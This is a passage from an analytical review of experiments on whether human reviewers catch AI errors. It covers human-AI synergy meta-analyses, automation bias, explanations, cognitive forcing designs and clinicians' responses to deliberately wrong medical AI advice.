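A human and an AI together can fall short of synergy and still do better than the AI alone. The staff in the example at the start of this section did this by removing a third of the AI's errors. In a summary-writing experiment by Lai and colleagues, which is in the 2024 dataset, people edited drafts written by an AI. On a scale up to 7, the drafts scored 4.7, the edited versions 5.5, and summaries that people wrote without AI 5.8. This counts as a loss in the synergy column, although the editors improved the AI's drafts considerably.

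Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the stricter baseline because most people who praise human-AI teams assume that the team will beat both of its members. Otherwise, one would simply use the better member. This baseline suits a manager who is free to choose between the human, the AI and the team, but it is less useful to one who has already decided, or is legally required, to have a person review the AI and wants to know whether that person catches any errors.

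The baseline is also biased upward, because the better of the two, human or AI, is picked after their scores are known. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 75% of the time, and an experiment measures each with an independent error of about 3 points. The higher score will average about 76.7%, so a team that is also right 75% of the time will appear to lose 1.7 points on average. A small negative synergy figure may therefore partly reflect this bias. The bias matters only when the person and the AI are close in accuracy, and it cannot explain losses as large as those in the experiments where the AI was well ahead.

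More seriously, nearly all these experiments measure average performance, which a reviewer can lower while reducing total harm, as the radiologist who rechecked cleared scans did. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this for settings such as radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. They recommend scoring systems in these settings by the expected harm from each kind of error, and also consider it appropriate there to compare the human-AI combination with the human alone. However, their data do not show that people prevent the worst mistakes.

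Fairness raises a similar problem, because two procedures with the same accuracy can make mistakes about different people. A pooled g does not show whether a reviewer shifted errors away from a disadvantaged group or onto it. An agency may also want a named official to be accountable for each decision, even if she never changes one, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. An agency that keeps a person involved for these reasons should not count on her to catch errors.

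The three researchers call for research into better ways of combining people and AI, and do not see their result as a case against combining them. In the announcement of the paper, Vaccaro said that some tasks may be better left entirely to people and others entirely to AI.

### Would people do better if they could learn?

The most detailed published criticism concerns the design of the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and none varied it to measure its effect.

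Synergy was −0.17 in the studies without feedback and 0.12 in those with it. Neither figure differs credibly from zero. The estimated gap between them is 0.34, and its 95% credible interval (−0.01 to 0.69) just includes zero. Nearly all of the advantage with feedback came from studies that also explained the AI's advice to participants. Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative and correlational, and they ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. In the three studies for which they had case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a better AI only when the task gave them informative signals.

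They cite a related objection by Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many experiments in this field do not give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right response. It would be unfair to conclude from such an experiment that people are biased.

Both objections are fair criticisms of what the 2024 result implies about human ability. They are weaker as a defence of reviewers in practice, because many workplaces resemble the experiments without feedback. A loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a caseworker may hear about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals. Berger and colleagues themselves point out that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. Their reanalysis suggests that institutions could improve reviewers' decisions by telling them promptly which ones turned out wrong, where this can be known.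 AutoAnalysis estimated no greater synergy with newer systems, which gives little reason to expect reviewers' contribution to improve by itself.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Feedback can teach a reviewer when to distrust the AI, but it helps less if she would have made the same mistake herself. In this table, a caseworker and an AI each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no files wrong when working alone (90% accuracy). Only the number of mistakes they share changes from row to row.

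| Files that both get wrong | Correlation of their errors | AI errors on which she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 80 | 0.78 | 20 |

If she never questions an answer that matches her own, the last column shows the most she can catch. In the bottom row, her catch rate cannot exceed 20%, however careful she is.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out what this means for someone who does not know how good the AI is. They ask when she can use its forecasts and be certain of doing better than she would by ignoring them. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them would help her. Under uncertainty, she has a guarantee if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated, or negatively correlated, with her own. If the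 errors are positively correlated, she needs a further condition, which one can write as

$$\gamma < \delta\,(1 - R^2)$$

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that she considers possible, and γ is the largest covariance between the AI's errors and hers. R² is the share of the variation in the truth that her own forecasts explain.

Suppose the truth and the AI's forecasts both have a variance of 1, δ is 0.4 and γ is 0.2. For a novice whose forecasts explain 25% of the variation, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. This is more than 0.2, so some way of using the AI is sure to improve her forecasts. For an expert who explains 75%, it is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which is less than 0.2, so there is no such guarantee. The more accurate a forecaster is, the less she can safely rely on an AI that shares her blind spots. Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards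 automation, because the AI then mainly makes up for the person's weakness.

They also measured how closely the errors of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini correlated with people's. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was almost perfect (0.96). For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. The first figure may exaggerate how alike people and models think, because two forecasters who both say 50% before every coin toss will make identical errors without sharing any mistake in reasoning. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the latter was the only negative correlation in 12 attempts, and the resulting forecasts were barely better than what people could achieve alone.

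Byun and Wilder compare a person and an AI together with the person alone, so their theorem is about whether an AI helps a forecaster. The correlation is the part that helps answer whether a reviewer is a check on the AI, because it limits how often she will disagree with the AI when it is wrong.

A person can even decide worse with an AI than alone if they both rely on the same evidence. Kong and colleagues model a worker who treats the AI's advice as an independent second opinion, although it rests partly on facts she has already considered, a mistake psychologists call correlation neglect. In their model, a doctor who is right 80% of the time and gives full weight to an AI that is right 70% of the time will be right about 84% of the time if all the AI's evidence is new to her. If she already had all of it, she will be right only about 79% of the time, because she counts the same evidence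 twice. She would lose less accuracy if she trusted the AI less, so some underreliance can protect against this mistake.

### Do experts do better?

Most participants in the early experiments were not professionals, and a radiologist or tax auditor might notice errors that a crowd worker misses. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviews 44 articles published since 2018 on controlled experiments with experts, mostly physicians. It concludes that experts and AI together outperform either alone when both perform at similarly high levels.

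A simple calculation helps to explain why it matters whether the human and the AI are similarly accurate. If an AI is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, an expert is right in 70%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 32 cases out of 100. The expert will be right in only 3.5 of these, and to improve on the AI she has to tell them apart from the 28.5 in which the AI is right. If both are right in 90% of cases, they will disagree in 18 and each will be right in nine, so the expert has more AI errors to correct and fewer right answers to overrule by mistake.

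The conclusion fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis only loosely. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when people were better than the AI, but did not test whether a small gap between them was better than a large one. They also found the same average synergy, −0.23, for experts and non-experts. Expertise therefore seems to help mainly when the person is at least about as good as the AI. Many of the experiments in the review by Buschmeyer and colleagues were very small. Some had only two or three physicians, so one unusually good or bad physician could easily have decided the result. One of the larger studies outside medicine had 32 employees of an Italian tax audit office.

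### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments the person and the AI both make the whole decision, and the person then chooses between the two answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that it would be better to give each of them the part of the task that they do best. In 2024 they found only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance, with an average synergy of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with almost anything. One was the summary experiment, in which the AI drafted and people edited. The other two were more successful:

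- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists look at an analysis of each patient and tell the AI which features mattered, after which the AI made the assessment. It was right in 93% of cases, compared with 87% without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone.
- Hemmer and colleagues trained an AI to estimate, for each image, whether it or a person was more likely to classify it correctly. It kept the images on which it was more confident and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for people.

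More studies have now tried dividing the work between humans and AI. In AutoAnalysis, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) than those without. These results are exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so the synergy result could well be due to chance.

Even if dividing the work between people and an AI raises accuracy, it can do so by removing human review. In the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people were much less accurate than the AI overall, but adding them still improved accuracy because they decided only the images on which the AI predicted they would do better. Nobody reviewed the other images, so nobody could catch the AI's confident mistakes. A benefits office that worked this way would make many of its decisions by automated means alone.

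## Why do reviewers accept wrong advice, and what reduces it?

A reviewer cannot catch an error that she would have made herself. She also misses some that she would have avoided without the AI, because its advice changes how she looks at the case. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) and Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the causes of accepting wrong advice from conventional computer aids. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) does the same for AI and compares its results with those of both earlier reviews. It covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies were in healthcare, five in national security, and three each in finance and public administration. The review summarises the studies in words and computes no average effects, so it shows which causes recur but not how much each one matters.

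### Checking takes effort

Goddard and colleagues found that people rely more on automated advice when the task is complex, the workload is high or time is short. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task to do, and it grew with the difficulty of verifying that the aid was right. For example, a caseworker is more likely to accept the figure on the screen for an applicant's income if checking it means reconstructing it from a year of irregular invoices than if it means reading one payslip.

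In a study by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), 93 people chose between job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly decided more accurately. Participants checked less when the dashboard gave each candidate a single matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not measurably worse.

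Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision seems to do little. In the same experiment, participants checked more when they knew that the AI could err, but not when the researchers stressed their responsibility. Goddard and colleagues had earlier listed accountability as a possible remedy, but Lyell and Coiera had concluded that it does not work alone. Making caseworkers sign for every decision shows who is responsible, but it may not make them check more carefully. High stakes do not reliably help either. When Sato and colleagues (2020) gave 40 people an alarm system that was right 70% of the time, those in the high-risk condition trusted it more.

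### A good record makes the next error harder to catch

Lyell and Coiera also noted the paradox that people place more trust in a more accurate system, and people who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails. They need not be lazy or irrational. Suppose a full check takes five minutes and always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong in 10% of files, a caseworker finds one error for every 50 minutes of checking. If it is wrong in 1%, she finds one for every 500 minutes, which is more than a working day, and a colleague who skips the checks will still be right 99 times in 100.

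First impressions also affect how much people rely on a system. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, though the second group underestimated the system. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that people carry over trust from one AI to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. If a bank replaces a reliable credit model with a worse one, its staff may therefore keep trusting the new one for a while.

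### Expertise, confidence and knowledge of AI

Romeo and Conti, like Goddard and colleagues, found that experience in the subject is the best protection, but it is only partial. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) with 27 radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more prone to errors of commission, which here meant accepting a risk category that was too high. Errors of omission were about as common in all groups.

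Goddard and colleagues also counted confidence as protective, but later evidence is mixed. Some studies found that more confident clinicians were more accurate, but in one by Bond and colleagues (2018), confidence predicted accuracy only among the more specialised of two groups of doctors. The less specialised group was more likely to follow wrong advice, regardless of how confident they were. A low opinion of AI also offers little protection. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it.

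A little knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, may be worse than none. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 people classify aeroplanes with AI advice. Those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to relying on it when they should. Romeo and Conti conclude that AI literacy reduces automation bias. That may be true of extensive knowledge, but a half-day course could lead sceptical novices to over-rely. The experiment can't confirm this, because the groups already differed in other ways before it began.

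### Time pressure, and seeing the answer first

People who see the AI's answer before forming their own may use it as their starting point, which psychologists call anchoring, and then look for evidence that fits it. Agudo and colleagues (2024) saw this in a task about a defendant's guilt, where people followed wrong advice more often if they received it before judging the case.

The time reviewers have affects how strongly the AI's suggestion anchors their judgement. Cao and colleagues (2023) separately limited how long 40 participants had before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. With less time afterwards, the suggestion influenced them more, and with more time beforehand, they trusted their own judgement more. The effect was weaker for spatial reasoning puzzles than for estimating how many objects were in a picture. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) likewise found that more time helps people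 move away from the AI's answer. If an institution allows a fixed time per case, whether reviewers spend it before or after seeing the advice may therefore matter.

### Does showing the AI's answer help when the AI is wrong?

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They collected 1,886 questions that ranged from science and long texts to spotting deception by an AI, and picked out those on which the model was least confident, since an institution would be most likely to send these to a person. They analyzed 122 of these questions, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

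Members of the public, recruited online, answered the questions in one of three ways. Some worked unaided, and others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For the rest, the model split each question into smaller ones, passed those it had low confidence on to the person, and assembled the final answer itself.

| Share of final answers that were right | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
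|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Shown the model's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Delegated subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right (95% interval 5.8 to 29.0). Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7), which could easily be due to chance. People corrected 24.6% of the model's errors but answered wrongly on 39.1% of the questions it had got right. Overall, they were right in 38.3% of cases, against 37.7% for the model alone, so their review barely improved accuracy.

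Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two columns as overreliance. That difference is weak evidence by itself, since right answers help more than wrong ones. It is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the gap between the two gains anywhere from −2 to 26 points. Their better evidence is that 61% of participants adopted a suggestion on questions the model got wrong. But those who rejected the suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one, who could still be right because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Most people would have failed these questions with or without the advice, so making them more sceptical could have raised their accuracy by only a few points.

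The delegated subtasks produced no gain, not even a lopsided one. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points where the model was right, though this could be chance. On the questions about deception, every final answer was wrong, because the model's subtasks covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues suggest that people over-rely less when they answer subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But the paper also describes an interface that showed participants the model's proposed answer to each subtask, so it is unclear whether hiding the answers reduced over-reliance.

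Their reading of individual questions agrees with Lyell and Coiera. Suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. They did harm on tedious questions, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where people accepted the suggestion instead of doing the careful work they would otherwise have done.

### When people reject good advice instead

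In some settings, underreliance is the more common error. The studies point to people who know little about AI, people who have seen it fail early, and experts with well-established routines. The 223 dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues (2025) tended to rely on the AI too little, and mental health practitioners are known for their reluctance to use AI at all. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) proposed that people trust machines with calculation and other people with social or ethical judgement. This cannot fully explain reliance, because participants in their own experiment followed AI advice about whether to cooperate with another person over money, even when it contradicted what they knew about that person.

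A few studies found no automation bias. Selten and colleagues (2023), with 124 police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), with 114 mental health professionals, found that people accepted advice that matched their own judgement and doubted advice that did not. Romeo and Conti object that this does not explain why some people follow wrong advice despite their reluctance, as Gaube's radiologists did. For an institution, such selective reviewers are still hardly better than reviewers who accept everything, because they approve the AI's errors when they share them and reject its advice when it could have corrected their own.

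It is hard to get reviewers to accept less wrong advice without also making them reject more correct advice. If a reviewer overrides the AI whenever her doubt passes a certain level, a warning to be more sceptical lowers that level for all advice, whether correct or wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 files. Before the warning, the reviewer catches 40% of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs, which leaves 60 + 27 = 87 errors. After the warning, she catches 55% and overturns 6%, which leaves 45 + 54 = 99. Her review now reduces the total number of errors by only 1, compared with 13 before the warning. A remedy therefore has to improve her ability to tell good advice from bad.

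### Why the evidence on explanations seems to conflict

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found no significant effect of explanations, and Romeo and Conti call them "often insufficient" to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In AutoAnalysis, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found greater augmentation when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002).

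An explanation may give the reviewer something to check, such as a figure or a line in a document, or it may make the AI look competent, so that she accepts more of its advice, right or wrong. Romeo and Conti found many examples of the second effect. In a personnel selection task with 1,403 participants, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not undo the harm of wrong advice, and that complex ones added to people's mental load. But when Jacobs and colleagues (2021) studied 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the explanations with the least information misled them most when the AI was wrong.

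Across five experiments with 731 people, many of them solving mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task oneself, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots. Tracing a path already drawn through a large maze is quicker than finding one, but checking an explanation of why a claimant is likely to commit fraud may not save effort in the same way.

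The three findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Suppose an explanation merely makes a reviewer more willing to agree. Where the AI is right, her accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, and where it is wrong, it falls from 50% to 40%. The effect on her overall accuracy depends on how good the AI is:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 90% of cases | 72.5% | 80.5% |
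| AI right in 50% of cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Her catch rate, in both rows | 50% | 40% |

With the good AI, explanations clearly improve performance over working alone, which would count as more augmentation in AutoAnalysis. With the poor AI, they don't change performance, and an average over many systems of varying quality could come out close to zero, as in 2024. In both cases the reviewer catches fewer errors, which is Romeo and Conti's concern. Vaccaro and colleagues found greater augmentation where the AI was better than the people (p = 0.007), which fits this account because anything that makes people follow a better AI more often will raise their scores.

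This account is possible, but the data do not test it. Explanations from language models can also contain information, such as a calculation or a source, that a heat map laid over a scan does not, and some of the gain in AutoAnalysis may come from that. The result on explanations is exploratory, like the results on dividing the work, and Vaccaro and colleagues give no corresponding result for synergy. It does not show that explanations make people better at catching errors.

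### Forcing people to think

Cognitive forcing functions are steps in an interface that make people engage with a case before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried three versions with 199 people who were substituting ingredients in meals. One version showed the AI's advice only on request, another showed it after a delay, and the third showed it only after the person had made a first decision, which they could then revise.

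People over-relied on the AI significantly less with these designs than with ordinary explanations when it was wrong, and did about as well when it was right. They also found the designs more demanding and trusted them less, and they generally performed worst with the versions they liked best. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists measure as "need for cognition", so the people who most need the intervention may benefit least from it.

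Later tests gave mixed results. *AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgements, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. The paper also cites a study of a milder design, in which the AI showed only part of its solution. People followed wrong answers less than with no explanation, but showing them the complete solution worked better.

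The most detailed recent test looked at language models that propose a plan before they write. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Everyone saw the same AI plan and draft for each task, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

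Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Doing both exercises was apparently no better and possibly worse. Users found the "what if" question more helpful, so user satisfaction was again a poor guide to what worked. Ghosh and colleagues offered every group a bonus for good feedback, including on any problems they noticed, so even the control group may have had more reason to look for errors than an employee with a queue of drafts. Each kind of error also appeared in only one task, so the experiment cannot show which kinds the questions help people find.

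Whether forcing is worth the time depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose a step adds two minutes to each of the 60 files a caseworker reviews in a day, or two hours in total, and raises the share of the AI's errors she catches by 20 percentage points, which would be a large effect. If the AI is wrong in 10% of files, she catches 1.2 more errors a day, at 100 minutes each. If it is wrong in 1%, each additional catch takes 1,000 minutes. A hospital might spend that long to find a missed tumour, but few offices would to find a misfiled form. Those offices could reserve the step for cases where an error would do the most harm.

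A remedy that works in one setting may not work in another because many conditions influence its effect. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, 2025) identified 24 factors that affect how well people and AI perform together, and found that they depend on one another, often in non-linear ways. For example, a question about assumptions may help a rested editor but only annoy a nurse at the end of a night shift.

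### Judging the case before seeing the advice

One of Buçinca's forcing designs, in which the person decides before seeing the AI's advice, is simple enough for almost any workplace. Romeo and Conti favour this approach, as do Agudo and colleagues, who would let people make the decision and use the AI for a second opinion.

Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared showing doctors the AI's advice first with having them judge first, in a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the advice first improved their accuracy overall, but also made wrong advice more influential. When the doctors judged first, they tended to stick to their own diagnosis if the AI disagreed. If it agreed, they later trusted it too much. Having staff judge first therefore protects an institution against bad advice but loses some of the benefit of good advice, and the loss outweighs the protection if the AI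 is much better than the staff.

The larger drawback is that the AI saves reviewers no time if they must first decide every case unaided, and many institutions bought it to save time. Institutions could instead ask for a first judgement on a random sample of cases, which would take much less work and still allow them to estimate how often advice changes decisions for the worse.

Cabitza and colleagues (2024) later tested a different approach with 16 orthopaedists who were looking for fractures in spinal X-rays. The AI showed them similar past cases, some that supported their first impression and some that contradicted it, but gave no diagnosis. Romeo and Conti consider this a promising way to make doctors reflect without giving them an answer to copy.

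### Training and confidence displays

Training people in the subject has more evidence behind it than warning them about AI. Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that, among 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds, those trained in wound care agreed less often with false AI advice. Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave some of 40 students background knowledge about lending, and these students relied less on wrong predictions about loans. General messages about AI had weaker effects. People in Kupfer's experiment checked more when told that the AI could err. But Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference when they gave 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI beforehand. In a simulation with 160 students by Tatasciore and Loft (2025), feedback meant to correct people's level of trust did not help.

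Nourani and colleagues recommend sessions that show future users examples of both correct and wrong outputs. The proposal is sensible given their finding on first impressions, but the studies in Romeo and Conti's review do not show how much it would raise the catch rate or how long the effect would last.

Several researchers have proposed that the AI should display its confidence so that reviewers know which advice to check. Romeo and Conti report that researchers recommend this more often than they test it. In Buçinca's experiment, showing the AI's uncertainty was one of two simple approaches that reduced overreliance less than cognitive forcing did.

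A confidence display can only help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On 191 questions of mixed types, the best method of estimating GPT-5-mini's confidence reached 0.81. On 306 questions about deception, none of the 39 methods they tried did noticeably better than 0.5. The model got about 77% of these right, so showing "77% sure" next to every answer would have been accurate on average but would not have helped a reviewer choose which answers to check.

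## Do clinicians catch the errors of medical AI?

In their 2012 review of 74 studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt calculated that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong by themselves would get about 25 wrong if the system's advice were wrong every time. The systems studied were conventional computer aids. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, most healthcare experiments have tested discrete decisions, such as whether to prescribe a particular drug, and few have tested estimates on a continuous scale.

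Recent reviews cover modern AI, but they mostly report performance averaged over the AI's right and wrong outputs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely achieve full complementarity, or synergy. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they judged the case first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review (a survey that maps a field), covers 140 studies. Most reported benefits, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

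Results also differ between specialties. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues combined 11 prospective studies of melanoma detection, with more than 2,500 patients but only 50 dermatologists. The AI systems performed about as well as the dermatologists, according to HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports some evidence that doctors using AI were even more accurate. But Lyu and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI for digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, and found no significant improvement in readers' overall performance.

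These averages don't measure how often clinicians catch the AI's errors. To estimate that, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong, and the easiest way to get enough of those cases is to deliberately insert errors.

### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

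| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Calculated accuracy over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The third column shows the catch rate, which was below half in every group. All three groups also overrode nearly a fifth or more of the correct suggestions. The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases (70%), so only the very experienced readers did better than the "AI", by about one percentage point. The inexperienced readers had nearly equal catch and false-override rates (19.8% and 20.3%), as would be expected if they could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. This comparison may slightly understate their ability, because a reader could reject a wrong category and then pick another wrong one.

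The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between the radiologists' results with correct advice and with wrong advice. It doesn't measure how much wrong advice harmed them compared with reading unaided. They had suggestions throughout, so part of the gap is the help they got from the correct ones. Goddard and colleagues' 26% is the increase in risk from wrong advice, which is one reason the two results look so different.

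The result is also limited because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its mistakes. A real system may fail on subtle cancers or unusual images, where the error could be harder or easier to notice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

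The high error rate lowers the accuracy in the last column, but it does not necessarily exaggerate the problem. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion in almost every third case has more opportunity to become suspicious than one who sees one in every fiftieth. If the AI is wrong less often in a real clinic, radiologists there could catch a smaller share of its errors. They could also catch a larger share, because they would be responsible for real patients.

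### When the AI misses a cancer

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

These were errors of omission. Without AI, a typical reader found most of the cancers that the AI had overlooked, but found far fewer of them when shown AI results that left them unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The size of the drop is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the result agrees with older research on computer-aided detection,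 software that marks suspicious spots on an image. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites experiments in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers that they had recognised unaided.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. These losses are much smaller than the gap in the mammography experiment, perhaps because people tend to keep an answer they have already committed to.

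The average can hide such losses even when the AI is often wrong. If this AI had been wrong in half of all cases and participants had reacted in the same way, they would still have gained about 4 points overall.

The problem also occurs outside imaging. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the decision support suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the system's help (p = 0.058), but their confidence did not vary with whether its suggestion was correct, so asking them which diagnoses they doubted would not have shown a supervisor where the system had misled them.

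### Which clinicians benefit, and which are misled

Liu and colleagues found that less experienced doctors benefit more from good advice than senior doctors do, but the mammography experiment showed that they are also easier to mislead. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of how doctors recognise a collapsed lung, concludes that the doctors who gain the most also face the most risk.

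Experienced clinicians tend to gain less from AI, but not always. In the same pneumothorax study, emergency medicine specialists, who were experienced doctors, improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a scoping review of 45 studies, which found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, but inconsistently across studies. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of AI assistance varied between individual radiologists, and that years of experience did not reliably predict it.

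A hospital therefore cannot assume that its senior staff will catch the AI's errors or that its junior staff will benefit most. It would have to test its own clinicians on cases with known answers. Each clinician would need to read many cases, because if a radiologist catches four of ten AI errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

### Doctors and language models

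A doctor who receives a fluent argument for a diagnosis from a language model may have to work through most of the case to check it, whereas a radiologist can look again at the spot that imaging software has marked.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured how far physicians follow wrong advice from ChatGPT-4o. They ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions if they wished. One group had the model's original suggestions. The other group had suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases, and reasoned less accurately.

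As with the mammograms, this compares wrong advice with unaltered advice. Physicians with no advice might have scored somewhere in between. The overall score also understates the loss in the affected cases, because only three of the six cases contained planted errors. If those errors didn't affect the other three cases, the average loss per affected case was twice the average over all six.

The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it does not show that training is useless, although some have read it that way. The course may have reduced the damage, perhaps greatly, but it did not eliminate it. This is still a problem for institutions that rely on AI literacy to make oversight work, because these physicians had taken a longer course than many employers are likely to offer.

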